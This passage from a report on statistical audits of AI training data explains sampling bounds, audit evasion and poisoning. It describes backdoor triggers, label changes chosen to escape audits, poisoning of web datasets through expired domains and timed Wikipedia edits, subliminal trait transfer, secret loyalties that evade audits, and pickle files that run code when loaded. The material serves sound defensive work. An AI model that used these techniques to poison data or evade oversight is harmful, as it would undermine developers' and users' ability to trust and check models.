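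Biologists use this calculation, known as capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They tag and release some animals, then see how many of the tagged ones turn up in a second catch. The two annotators of the coffee-ordering conversations found 15 and 9 defective ones, with 8 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 17, one more than the 16 they found between them.

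The estimate is reliable only if defects are about equally easy to find and one inspector's misses are unrelated to the other's. The table uses invented detection rates and average results to show what can happen when these conditions don't hold.

| Defects present | Found by each inspector | Found by both | Estimated total | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, all equally easy to find | 40 and 30 | 24 | 50 | 4 |
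| The same 50, plus 100 that neither can see | 40 and 30 | 24 | 50 | 104 |
| 50 easy ones (each inspector finds 90%) and 50 hard ones (each finds 10%) | 50 and 50 | 41 | 61 | 41 |
| 50 of each of two kinds (each inspector finds 90% of one kind and 10% of the other) | 50 and 50 | 9 | 278 | 9 |

Defects that neither inspector can see do not appear on either list, so adding 100 of them leaves the estimate at 50. Hard defects are nearly as misleading. In the third row, the inspectors found 59 defects and missed 41, but the estimate suggests that they missed only 2. Inspectors with different strengths cause the opposite error. In the last row, they found 91 of the 100 defects, but the estimate suggests that they missed most of them. The Air Force report described both problems in 1977.

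When two AI models used as inspectors agree, they may therefore have found nearly everything, or they may both be missing the same defects, which is quite possible if they learned from similar data. Using very different inspectors is still the better way to find defects, even though it makes the estimate less reliable. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) noted that several software studies had considered capture–recapture for deciding when to stop inspecting, but few had compared the predictions with the number of defects that actually remained.

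The method also can't be used when neither inspector finds anything, because there is no overlap to calculate from. It can work for wrong labels, which are often common enough to produce two long lists, but not for a few hundred poisoned documents in a billion.

### Label audits when the attacker knows the method

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026), Dey and Islam tested automated audits of training labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and an attack that changes labels but not images. A model trained with 1,500 wrong labels, or 3% of the total, classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when the images contained a faint wave pattern, the trigger. Other versions of the attack made models confuse dogs with cats or cars with trucks.

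An audit gives every image a score for how suspicious its label looks. The defender then deletes the most suspicious images and trains on the rest. Researchers usually compare audits by how well the scores separate wrong labels from right ones, but Dey and Islam also trained a model on the images that remained after each audit.

The audit with the better detection score did not always produce the safer model. In the dog-to-cat attack, the established method Confident Learning scored 0.959 on the usual measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Dey and Islam's audit, which compares each image with the average image of every class, scored 0.951. After each audit had deleted the same number of images, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time with Confident Learning and 26% with the class-average audit. The score depends on how an audit ranks all 50,000 images, but each audit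 deletes only the images near the top of its ranking. The same reversal occurred in two of the four attacks.

A developer can avoid this mistake by measuring sensitivity at the cut-off that the audit will use. But that figure can also fall sharply if the attacker knows which audit will be used. Against the ordinary dog-to-cat attack, the class-average audit caught 68% of the wrong labels at its normal cut-off. When the attacker changed only labels chosen to escape this audit, it caught 1.4%. A cruder audit, which counts how many similar images have a different label, protected the model less well against the ordinary attack but caught 58.5% of these changes.

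A bound based on the first figure would have been far too low. A clean sample of 3,000 puts prevalence below about 0.15% if sensitivity is 68%, but only below about 7% if sensitivity is 1.4%. The comparison is rough because the two sensitivities come from different rules for setting the cut-off, though the different rules are unlikely to explain a difference of nearly fifty times.

Evading the audit made the attack much weaker. Against the cruder audit, the attacker could place only 5 wrong labels without exceeding a given level of suspicion, compared with 579 against the class-average audit. Even with no audit, the evasive attacks worked less than 30% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary dog-to-cat attack. An audit can therefore be useful even when its sensitivity to the remaining poison is very low, because it restricts what the attacker can do. A bound on prevalence does not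 measure this benefit.

Dey and Islam also found a way to look for what an audit would miss without waiting for an attack. For each image, they considered changing the label to a particular other class, then counted how many of these changes the cruder, class-average audit would miss. The count was zero for trucks relabelled as deer, and there the audit removed the backdoor almost completely. The method needs correct labels to start with, and Dey and Islam trained models for only one of the 29 pairs of classes with a count of zero. It works because there are few enough possible label changes to check them all. An attacker who writes poisoned documents has far too many options to check.

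The study covers one dataset, one type of model and one trigger that worked as intended. The attacker could choose which labels to change but not what to change them to, so a less restricted attacker might evade the audits more easily.

### Starting from confirmed poison

SAGE, which Han and colleagues proposed in the same month, uses a few confirmed poisoned images to find the rest. It is meant for poisoned images with correct labels and slightly altered pixels. In an earlier trial that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of such images. SAGE therefore assumes that an expert has examined a few images closely enough to be sure about them. In the standard set-up for CIFAR-10, the expert has confirmed 2 poisoned images and 20 clean ones, two from each class. Software then compares every other image with these 22 and deletes those closer to the poisoned ones.

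With this small start, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average against three attacks, each meant to make a model misclassify one particular image. It deleted no more than about 2% of the training set. When the clean examples were chosen at random instead of in equal numbers from each class, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisoned images to do comparably well, and it deleted roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

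SAGE's sensitivity to the same kind of poison differed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, it found all 500 images poisoned with Bullseye Polytope when the limit on pixel changes was 8. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 images in 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 images poisoned by the same attack with the same limit. A developer who measured sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and used it for Tiny ImageNet would calculate a bound about half as high as it should be.

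Han and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE relies on the confirmed poisoned images being typical of the rest. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though each one would then be less effective. They have not tested how well SAGE would work against such an attack.

Someone also has to find the first poisoned images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 1% of the images were poisoned, so a random sample of about 470 has a 95% chance of containing at least two. If inspectors recognise only 14% of the poisoned images they see, they need a sample of about 3,400 for the same chance of finding at least two. With 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of one billion, they would need to sample about 19 million documents for that chance, even if they recognised every poisoned one.

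SAGE can therefore help a developer who has already found an attack or has examples from a similar one, but it does little for a developer whose inspectors found nothing in the sample and who wants to know what they might have missed.

Auditors of finished models also have trouble finding something they cannot specify in advance. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow secret loyalties into models and found that audits detected few of them, and only somewhat more when the auditors knew whom the loyalty favoured.

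### Bounds for defects like the seeded ones

If a developer's inspector finds 24 of 30 seeded documents and nothing in a random sample of 3,000, the developer can still claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.20% of the documents in the corpus have defects like the seeded ones. The bound also covers defects that look different, provided the inspector would catch them at least as often as the seeded ones. But the developer usually has no evidence that the inspector would catch a defect that often unless it resembles something in the test.

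A reader can judge the claim only if the developer describes the seeded defects. The description should state how many there were of each kind, how many the inspector found, who made them, and whether the inspector could have recognised them as fakes. If the results differ between kinds, each kind needs its own bound.

Whoever makes the seeded defects should know how the inspector works and try to get past it. Dey and Islam discovered how badly the class-average audit could fail only because they tested it with labels chosen to evade it. A bound based on such a test covers attackers who use the same evasion methods as the testers. If nobody has thought to seed a kind of defect, the test cannot show that the inspector's sensitivity to it is above zero, so a clean sample puts no upper limit on how common that defect is.

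## Whether the sample represents what the model was trained on

Even if an inspector recognises every defect, a sample only supports conclusions about the list it was drawn from. If the model trains on something else, a bound on defects that is correct for the list can be wrong for the training data. Advocates of sampling tend to assume that the two match, while much of the case for provenance records is based on the ways they can differ.

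### Data that changes after listing

Publishers of many large image datasets release only a table of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) how an attacker could exploit this delay. When a website's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put new images at the old addresses. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the about 400 million images listed in LAION-400M.

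An inspector could draw 3,000 images from the publisher's original copy, find no defects and correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of the images in that copy are defective. The bound would not apply to a copy that a developer downloaded from the same list a year later. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and could make a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

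They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack, and most changes to web images are probably innocent, since websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in the first version of Conceptual Captions, from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Six datasets now come with hashes, which let a developer reject any image that has changed, but doing this for Conceptual Captions would discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million remaining images. Distributing one stored copy of the images would avoid the problem, though cost, privacy and copyright often rule that out.

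An inspector also can't check images that have disappeared since the model was trained. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a table of 12.8 billion image links and captions, and 21.4% of the links failed to download. Suppose an inspector draws 3,000 links from such a table, 642 fail, and the other 2,358 images are clean. The upper bound on the defect rate is 0.13% for the images that still download, which is the right figure for a developer who downloads the dataset that day. But a model trained two years earlier may also have learned from the missing images, which the sample gives no information about.

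Inspecting live web pages is no safer. Wikipedia releases a copy of its English articles twice a month, and developers train on these copies. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the copying software would reach a given article. An attacker could insert false text just before that time. Editors might remove it within the hour, but it would stay in the copy. An inspector who sampled the live articles would then see only the corrected text.

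Some website owners use tools that send crawlers machine-generated text instead of the normal page, so an inspector who opens the site in a browser may see nothing wrong. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 564 distinct documents produced by such tools in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. They came from three addresses, all run by the tools' developers. The researchers also checked one independent installation of the data-poisoning tool and did not find it in the archive. The study therefore shows that crawlers do store such text, but it does not show that many ordinary websites are sending it.

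### Data filtered, repeated or generated in training

Developers usually filter a crawl before training on it, and filtering can raise the prevalence of defects. Suppose a sample with no defects bounds prevalence in a raw crawl at 0.1%. If a quality filter then keeps half of the defective documents but only a tenth of the sound ones, prevalence in the filtered corpus could be as high as 0.5%. An upper bound on the number of defective documents would still hold, since filtering cannot add any.

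Some developers also have an AI model rewrite the text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, rewriting removed poison that consisted of unnatural strings, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. An inspector who looks for the original wording of those claims might miss them in the rewritten text. The inspector should therefore sample the text after all filtering and rewriting.

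Training may also repeat some sources more than others, which changes their shares of what the model reads. If a source makes up 0.1% of the list and the model reads it ten times as often as everything else, it accounts for about 1% of what the model reads. Even if every document in that source were defective, a random sample of 3,000 from the list would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. To bound the defective share of what the model reads, the inspector has to draw documents in proportion to how often training uses them, which requires a record of that use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a way for a developer to prove which examples each training step used. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the batches themselves, so that later samples depend on the data that went into training.

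Some training data cannot be listed before training because it does not exist yet. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers during training and learns from the scores they receive, often from another AI model. The developer has to save the answers and scores as they appear and sample from the saved record.

### Fixing the data before the draw

Random sampling protects against a dishonest supplier only if the supplier cannot predict the sample. Researchers often start their random-number software from a fixed value so that others can repeat the selection. Zhang and colleagues used 42 when they chose machine-generated documents to check for errors, which was harmless because nobody had a reason to tamper with them. But a supplier who knew that a buyer would use 42 could run the same software, see which 3,000 documents it selected, and make sure those were sound.

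The solution is for the supplier to publish hashes of the data before anyone draws the random number that determines the sample, much as election officials select ballots for checking in public. The hashes will reveal any later change to the data.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, designed a system for suppliers who want to keep most of their data private. The supplier registers the hashes with several independent servers. A public network issues a new random value every three seconds, and a value issued after the servers register the hashes determines the sample. The supplier reveals only the selected items, and any it does not reveal count as failures. The selection is fair if at least one of the servers the buyer relies on is honest and too few operators of the random network collude to control its output.

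The same order of events matters when the units are training steps. *ReplayAudit* (2026) proposes checking a random sample of the steps in a fine-tuning run, and its formula for the chance of catching a bad step assumes that the set of bad steps is fixed before the sample is drawn.

A commitment does not show that the list is complete, because a supplier could leave poisoned documents off it and still train on them. Karamuk and colleagues say that checking for this requires a separate procedure. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a method in which the developer commits to the data and then publishes cryptographic proofs that the model results from training on that data. This would prevent secret additions but, like an origin record, would not protect against data that was already poisoned.

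### Several documents from the same website

The zero-defect bound treats every document as a separate piece of evidence. Pages from one website often share an author, a template or an attacker, so the thirtieth page from a site usually adds less evidence than the first. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of documents drawn from each website and *r* is the correlation between documents on the same site. If *r* is 0, pages from one site are no more alike than pages from different sites. If *r* is 1, either every page on a site is defective or none is. Lynn and Gabler trace the formula to a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish.

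Suppose an inspector picks 100 websites at random, reads 30 documents from each, and finds no defects. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9. The 3,000 documents then give about as much information as 3,000/3.9, or 769, independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3/769, or about 0.39%, instead of 0.1%.

| Correlation within websites | Design effect | Equivalent independent documents | Approximate 95% bound |
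|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 1.29 | 2,326 | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% |

These bounds are approximations because the design effect describes how much clustering widens the margin of error around an estimated share, whereas the zero-defect bound depends on the chance that every document drawn is sound. That chance can differ between two corpora with the same correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, the exact bound is about 0.32% if all the defects are on a small share of websites where roughly 10% of pages are defective, and about 0.22% if defect rates vary between websites according to a beta distribution. The approximate bound of 0.39% is higher than both, so it is conservative in these two cases.

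The correlation is harder to choose, because a sample with no defects gives no information about how defects cluster. It has to come from an earlier audit or a cautious assumption. For deliberate poisoning, it may be close to 1. Of the 564 machine-generated documents in Common Crawl, 495 came from a single site. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* points out that when the correlation is 1, only the number of sites counts, so reading more pages from the same 100 websites would not lower the bound.

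Drawing documents individually from the whole list avoids the penalty, as with the Slovak content farm. In the CommonPool audit, Hong and colleagues confirmed that 168 images were résumés of real people, 134 of them from three web hosts. From these they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. The concentration does not undermine the estimate, because the images in the audited subset were selected individually.

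### Deciding when to stop

The inspector must also decide before starting how many documents to read and what result would count as a failure. An inspector who restarts the count after every defect and stops after 3,000 sound documents in a row will always end up with a clean sample. If 0.1% of documents are defective, this takes about 19,000 documents on average.

The mistake can be less obvious. Suppose an inspector finds one defect in 3,000 documents and decides to read another 1,740. If those are all sound, the total is one defect in 4,740. If a sample of that size had been planned in advance, this result would also give a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the defect rate. But an inspector who accepts either no defects in the first 3,000 documents or one in 4,740 would pass a corpus with 0.1% defects about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. A factory's double sampling plan also allows a second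 sample, but its designers calculate the combined risk of both stages before inspection begins.

A dishonest supplier can hide failed attempts. Karamuk and colleagues consider a list of 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, from which a buyer sees a random 100. The sample misses all 10 bad items 35% of the time. If the supplier secretly registers five versions of the list, for example in different orders, and shows the buyer only the best result, the chance of escaping detection rises to 88%.

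Their system prevents this by having the buyer choose the audit's name in advance. An honest server accepts only one list under each name. The supplier could still see a bad result, blame a technical fault and ask to start again under a new name, so the buyer asks the servers whether they hold a list under the old one. If any of them does, the supplier has to complete that audit or fail it. But a real fault can then make an honest supplier fail.

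### Defects that no single document contains

All these calculations assume that an inspector could draw a single unit and recognise the defect in it. A comment recommending Citroën over Renault, like the planted text in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, is an ordinary opinion that an inspector would rightly pass. The harm comes from repeating the preference throughout the corpus. To notice the repetition, an inspector would have to know which companies to compare and count how often documents favour each one.

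Subliminal learning is even harder to detect. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers, then discarded every answer that contained anything other than three-digit numbers. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of the remaining answers, a "student" model could become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

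A reader would have no reason to call the numbers 412, 533 and 654 defective. Inspecting documents one by one therefore has a sensitivity close to zero, and even a very large clean sample gives no useful bound on the defect rate. Ordinary prose can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's paraphrases of other texts. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when the texts contradicted that preference.

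Software can estimate each example's influence on the trait without understanding the content. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods and found them unreliable for ranking whole examples. For one model, the top-ranked 30% of examples were enough to produce the full preference for dogs. For another, the rankings were almost useless for every animal except dogs. Ranking individual tokens usually worked better, possibly because the signal lies in a small share of tokens scattered over many examples. The best method overall compared teachers with different preferences, but a defender who does not know the attacker's aim is unlikely to have those teachers.

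Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf 50% of the time when these matched the instructions used in training and 13% of the time without any, compared with 9% before training. However, Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in commercial models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Evidence that traits pass between different models is also mixed.

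*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (October 2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new fine-tuning tasks, but also a method that can identify and prevent it without harming task performance. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) reports that a trait passed from an AI judge to the model it was scoring, and that the effect vanished when the researchers removed only the differences in the scores. They could not establish transfer in every combination of models and traits they tried. Where it did occur, an inspector who sampled only the written answers would have missed the scores, which carried the trait.

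When documents show no sign of a trait, a developer can test the model that generated them, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests. To do this, the developer needs a record of which models generated the data, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping for synthetic data. The record may have to include models earlier than the most recent one, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that once a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly as later models trained on the output of earlier ones.

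## Sampling what an automatic screen has passed

A developer who screens every document still doesn't know how many defects the screen let through. They are all in the passed pool, the documents the screen did not flag, so a random sample from that pool can put an upper bound on their number.

Checking only the flagged documents cannot show how many defects the screen has missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for filters that pick out relevant items for review, such as sentences on one subject in company reports. The mathematics is the same if "relevant" means defective. Even if a reviewer read every flagged document, the results would be the same whether none or all of the passed documents were defective, so a bound that holds in both cases has to allow for all of them being defective.

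### Bounding what the screen missed

Before anyone inspects a document for the audit, the developer finalizes the screen and writes down which pool to sample, how to draw from it and what confidence level to use. In the simplest design, the inspector randomly draws a set number of different documents from those that passed the screen and counts the defects.

The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is the largest number of defects in the pool that would still give at least a 2.5% chance of finding as few as the sample contained. If the sample contains no defects, this is the same zero-defect bound, applied to the passed pool instead of the whole corpus.

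In the paper's worked example, a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. If an inspector reads 300 of the other 70,000 and finds none that are relevant, the inspector can be 97.5% confident that the filter missed at most 853. Finding one relevant sentence raises the bound to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668. A developer who had promised to keep the misses below 1% of the corpus, or 1,000 sentences, would fail if the inspector found even one.

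These figures assume that the inspector makes no mistakes. If the developer knows a minimum for the inspector's sensitivity, they can divide the bound by that minimum, as before.

### How much the screen caught

A bound of 853 misses would be good for a filter that had caught 20,000 relevant sentences but poor for one that had caught 500. Filters are therefore usually judged by recall, the share of all relevant items that they flag. In an inspection for defects, recall is the screen's sensitivity on the corpus inspected.

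Bounding recall takes a second random sample, from the flagged pool. In the same example, an inspector reads 500 of the 30,000 flagged sentences and finds 100 that are relevant. With 97.5% confidence, the flagged pool then contains at least 4,983 relevant sentences. Recall is lowest when the filter caught as few as possible and missed as many as possible, so it is at least

4,983/(4,983 + 853) = 85.4%.

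As with the earlier joint bound on prevalence, the two 97.5% limits together give at least 95% confidence.

Sampling the items a screen has passed tests it on defects that are really in the corpus, so it avoids the doubt about whether seeded defects resemble real ones. But it works poorly when defects are rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a corpus in which 1% of items are relevant. An audit that bounds the misses at 0.5% of the corpus guarantees only that recall is at least 50%.

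Recall averages a screen's sensitivity over all defects, so it can be high even when the screen misses every defect of one kind. A screen that catches five million spam pages and misses all 250 poisoned documents has a recall above 99.99%.

### Why the screen has to be fixed first

Suppose the inspector finds two missed sentences among the 300. The developer adds a rule to the filter that catches both, then reports the bound for a sample with no misses. Because the developer wrote the rule to fit the sample, the new filter would show no misses there however many other relevant sentences remained in the pool, so the stated confidence is meaningless.

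The mistake is easy to make because studying misses is a natural way to improve a screen. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow developers to use the old sample for that purpose, but the improved screen then needs a fresh sample. Even learning only that a screen failed its audit reveals something about where the misses are.

A developer who wants to choose among several screens can specify them all in advance and split the risk of error between them. In the paper's example, three versions of a filter flag 15%, 30% and 38% of the corpus. An inspector reads 300 items from each version's passed pool and finds nothing relevant. The upper bounds on missed relevant items are then 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the corpus, so a developer with a 1% target can choose the version that flags 30%. Splitting the risk modestly increases the number of items to read per version. Showing with 95% confidence that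 at most 1% of a passed pool is relevant takes 299 clean items for a single version and 528 for each of ten.

If the target is also fixed in advance and each version flags everything the previous one does, the developer can avoid splitting the risk. The developer audits the version that flags the most first, then versions that flag progressively less, stopping at the first failure and using the last version that passed.

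### Elusion tests in lawsuits

American courts have argued about such samples for years. During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, which it often finds with keyword searches or software. Lawyers use the term "null set" for the documents these methods don't select. Elusion is the share of the null set that is relevant, and an elusion test estimates it from a random sample.

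The court order in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a case about a prescription drug, settled a dispute over whether to require a random sample of the null set, the documents that a keyword search did not return. The two sides had agreed on the search but not on what should follow it. The plaintiffs wanted the sample, while the defendants proposed further discussions if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of document were missing. The plaintiffs' proposal was stronger, because people who have not seen the missing documents may have no grounds for suspecting that they exist.

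The judge agreed with the plaintiffs. According to CloudNine's *Court Sides with Plaintiff's Proposal, Orders Random Sample of the Null Set*, the defendants had to hand over any relevant documents found in the sample. The defendants had objected to the expense, but the National Law Review quotes the judge as finding that they had offered no evidence of that expense.

A patent case about neck-worn fans illustrates what such a test can establish. According to the law firm Sidley, the parties were in dispute over missing emails, and a court-appointed official had the plaintiff redo part of its search and run an elusion test. A sample of 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 contained two relevant documents. That suggests about 490 missed relevant documents in the whole set, with a 95% upper bound of about 1,550.

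A low elusion rate can make a bad search look good. In one 2025 case, sampling showed that 2.5% to 3% of a company's documents were relevant and that the company had handed over less than 4% of the relevant ones. Its search did about as well as picking documents at random, but a sample of what it left behind would have shown an elusion rate of only about 3%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, therefore recommends sampling both the null set and the documents that reviewers have already judged.

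In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the parties disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion, and about how large the sample should be. Sidley reports that the plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of 2 percentage points, and the defendants wanted 95% with a margin of 5. By the standard formula, the plaintiffs' proposal would require about 3,400 documents and the defendants' 385. A margin of 5 points is of little use for an elusion rate of 3%, but if none of the 385 documents were relevant, the zero-defect bound would put elusion below 0.8%.

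### Rare misses in five million police reports

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) combines a screen with a random sample to count Texas car crashes in which police recorded that someone was pregnant. A list of search terms flagged 6,840 of 5,018,079 crash reports, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of those. The model then read 499,306 reports drawn at random from the unflagged ones. It picked out 45, and human readers confirmed 14 of the 42 candidates they checked. Scaled up to all the unflagged reports, this result implies that the search terms missed about 148 relevant reports and had a recall of 97.3%.

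The sample had to be very large because misses were rare. A random sample of 3,000 passed reports would have contained no misses about 92% of the time, and the 95% upper bound would then have been about 5,000 missed reports, nearly as many as the search had found.

The estimate also depends on the model, since a report missed by both the search terms and the model would not be counted. If the model had found only half of the missed reports it read, the true number would be about 296 instead of 148. Rafe and Das say that a random sample large enough to test for this would be impractical. Human readers checked 1,446 reports, including all 546 to which the model had given a probability of 10% or more, and found no pregnancies. The researchers then searched for 27 further expressions in the 456,920 reports with the model's lowest score. Two reports matched, and neither described a pregnancy.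 These checks are reassuring about reports that the model found slightly suspicious or that use one of the extra expressions, but they give little information about pregnancies described in other ways.

### A few hundred defects among a billion documents

Suppose a screen removes 1% of a corpus of one billion documents. An inspector who recognises every defect reads 3,000 of the remaining 990 million and finds none. With 95% confidence, at most 0.0998% of the passed documents are defective, or about 988,000.

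Without any screen, the same clean sample from the whole corpus would have given an upper bound of about 998,000 defects. Even if the screen removed millions of defects, it shrank the pool by just 1%, and the bound depends only on the sample and the size of the pool.

The result is useful evidence of bulk quality. It gives 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of the documents about to enter training have no flaw the inspector can recognise. But like a clean sample from the whole corpus, it is almost no evidence that an attacker hasn't planted 250 poisoned documents.

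Showing that fewer than 250 defects remain would take a clean sample of about 11.8 million documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a limit on the factor by which any audit can improve on this. Let *N*₀ be the size of the passed pool and *m* the number of missed defects that the audit has to rule out. Suppose the audit passes a pool with *m* or more defects at most 5% of the time, and almost always passes a pool with none. When the pool has no defects, the audit must then inspect at least about 0.95*N*₀/*m* documents on average, which here is about 3.8 million. The limit applies even if the audit chooses each document based on what it has already found, and it requires no assumption about where in the pool the defects are.

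### Sampling by risk score

Most screens give each document a score and flag those above a cut-off, so a developer could concentrate inspections on documents that scored just below it. The National Law Review describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs proposed a similarly targeted approach, using software to identify the likely relevant documents among those nobody had reviewed, while the defendants wanted a plain random sample of 10% to 20% of the documents.

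Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day. The company wants to know what share of its users' views go to content that breaks a given rule. Software gives each item a risk score, and the chance of drawing an item is proportional to

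number of views × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of selection. An AI model then judges whether each sampled item breaks the rule, without using the risk score.

The draw favours suspicious items, so the raw share of violations in this sample would greatly overstate how common they are. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be drawn as another counts a tenth as much. With these weights, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, at least while the sample is large enough.

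In three policy areas, the method's sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as a sample drawn by views alone. The company keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check the estimates. In a simulation with known answers, the method narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Making the score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimate within 0.3% of the true value.

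Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the simulated sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. Low-scoring items had become so unlikely to be sampled that the few selected carried very large weights, and the estimate depended mostly on them.

Dobi and colleagues also analyse mistakes by the AI model that does the labelling. As in disease surveys, false alarms distort the estimate much more than misses do when violations are rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items, the estimate will be 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. The company therefore doesn't trust sudden rises until people have checked them. It also measures the model's error rates on items drawn by the same sampling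 method, since mistakes may be more common on risky or popular content.

Pinterest's method of calculating intervals fails when a sample contains no violations, because the estimate and its margin of error are then both zero. In that case, a developer has to use an upper bound instead.

### When the score is misleading

Suppose the developer from the earlier example divides the same 3,000 inspections by risk score. The inspector reads 2,000 of the 9.9 million documents in the top-scoring 1% of the passed pool and 1,000 of the other 980.1 million, and finds all 3,000 sound.

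In the worst case, every missed defect is in the low-scoring part, so only the 1,000 inspections there count. They give an upper bound of 0.299% on prevalence in that part, or about 2.9 million defective documents, which is about three times the upper bound of 988,000 from an even sample of the same size. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method for divided pools, which bounds each part separately and adds the results, is more cautious still and gives an upper bound of about 3.6 million.

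The developer can get a bound lower than the even sample gives only by assuming that the score is informative. The table shows how much the bound depends on that assumption.

| Assumed minimum share of missed defects in the top-scoring 1% | 95% upper bound on missed defects |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 million |
| 1% (no better than chance) | 988,000 |
| 10% | 142,000 |
| 50% | 29,500 |
| 90% | 16,500 |

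A good score would make an attack much easier to find. If all 250 poisoned documents scored in the top 1%, an inspector sampling at random from that 1% would need to read about 118,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 11.8 million when sampling evenly from the whole dataset.

The assumption that missed defects score close to the cut-off is reasonable for accidental flaws, since spam that passes a spam filter probably still has a high score. It is much weaker for deliberate poisoning, because an attacker who writes documents to get past a screen is trying to lower their scores and may get them well below the cut-off. The developer can seed defects and see where the ones that pass rank, but the result applies only to defects like the seeded ones.

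A safer plan is to sample mostly from the whole passed pool, evenly, and take the rest from the highest-scoring documents. If inspectors find no defects in 2,500 documents from the whole pool and another 500 from its top 1%, the upper bound on missed defects is about 1.2 million, regardless of how well the score predicts them. If at least half of the missed defects are in the top 1%, the bound falls to about 108,000.

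## What can be sampled in a model file

All these bounds need a list of units that an inspector can draw and judge one at a time. A corpus provides such a list, because each document is either sound or defective. A model file holds billions of weights, but a backdoor depends on many of them in combination, so an inspector who drew 3,000 weights at random would have no grounds for calling any one of them defective.

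An inspector who wants a bound therefore has to choose another unit, and the choice determines what a clean sample can limit.

| Unit | What a clean sample can limit |
|---|---|
| A file in a repository | The share of files that run malicious code when someone opens them |
| A prompt given to one model | The share of similar prompts on which the model misbehaves |
| A block of steps in a training run | The number of blocks in which the trainer departed from the agreed procedure |
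| A whole model | The share of models in a collection with a kind of backdoor that the audit can recognise |

### Files that run code when opened

Many model files use Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the model, which can include importing and running a function. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a system command as soon as someone loads the model. Newer formats such as Safetensors are safer because they store only data in a fixed layout.

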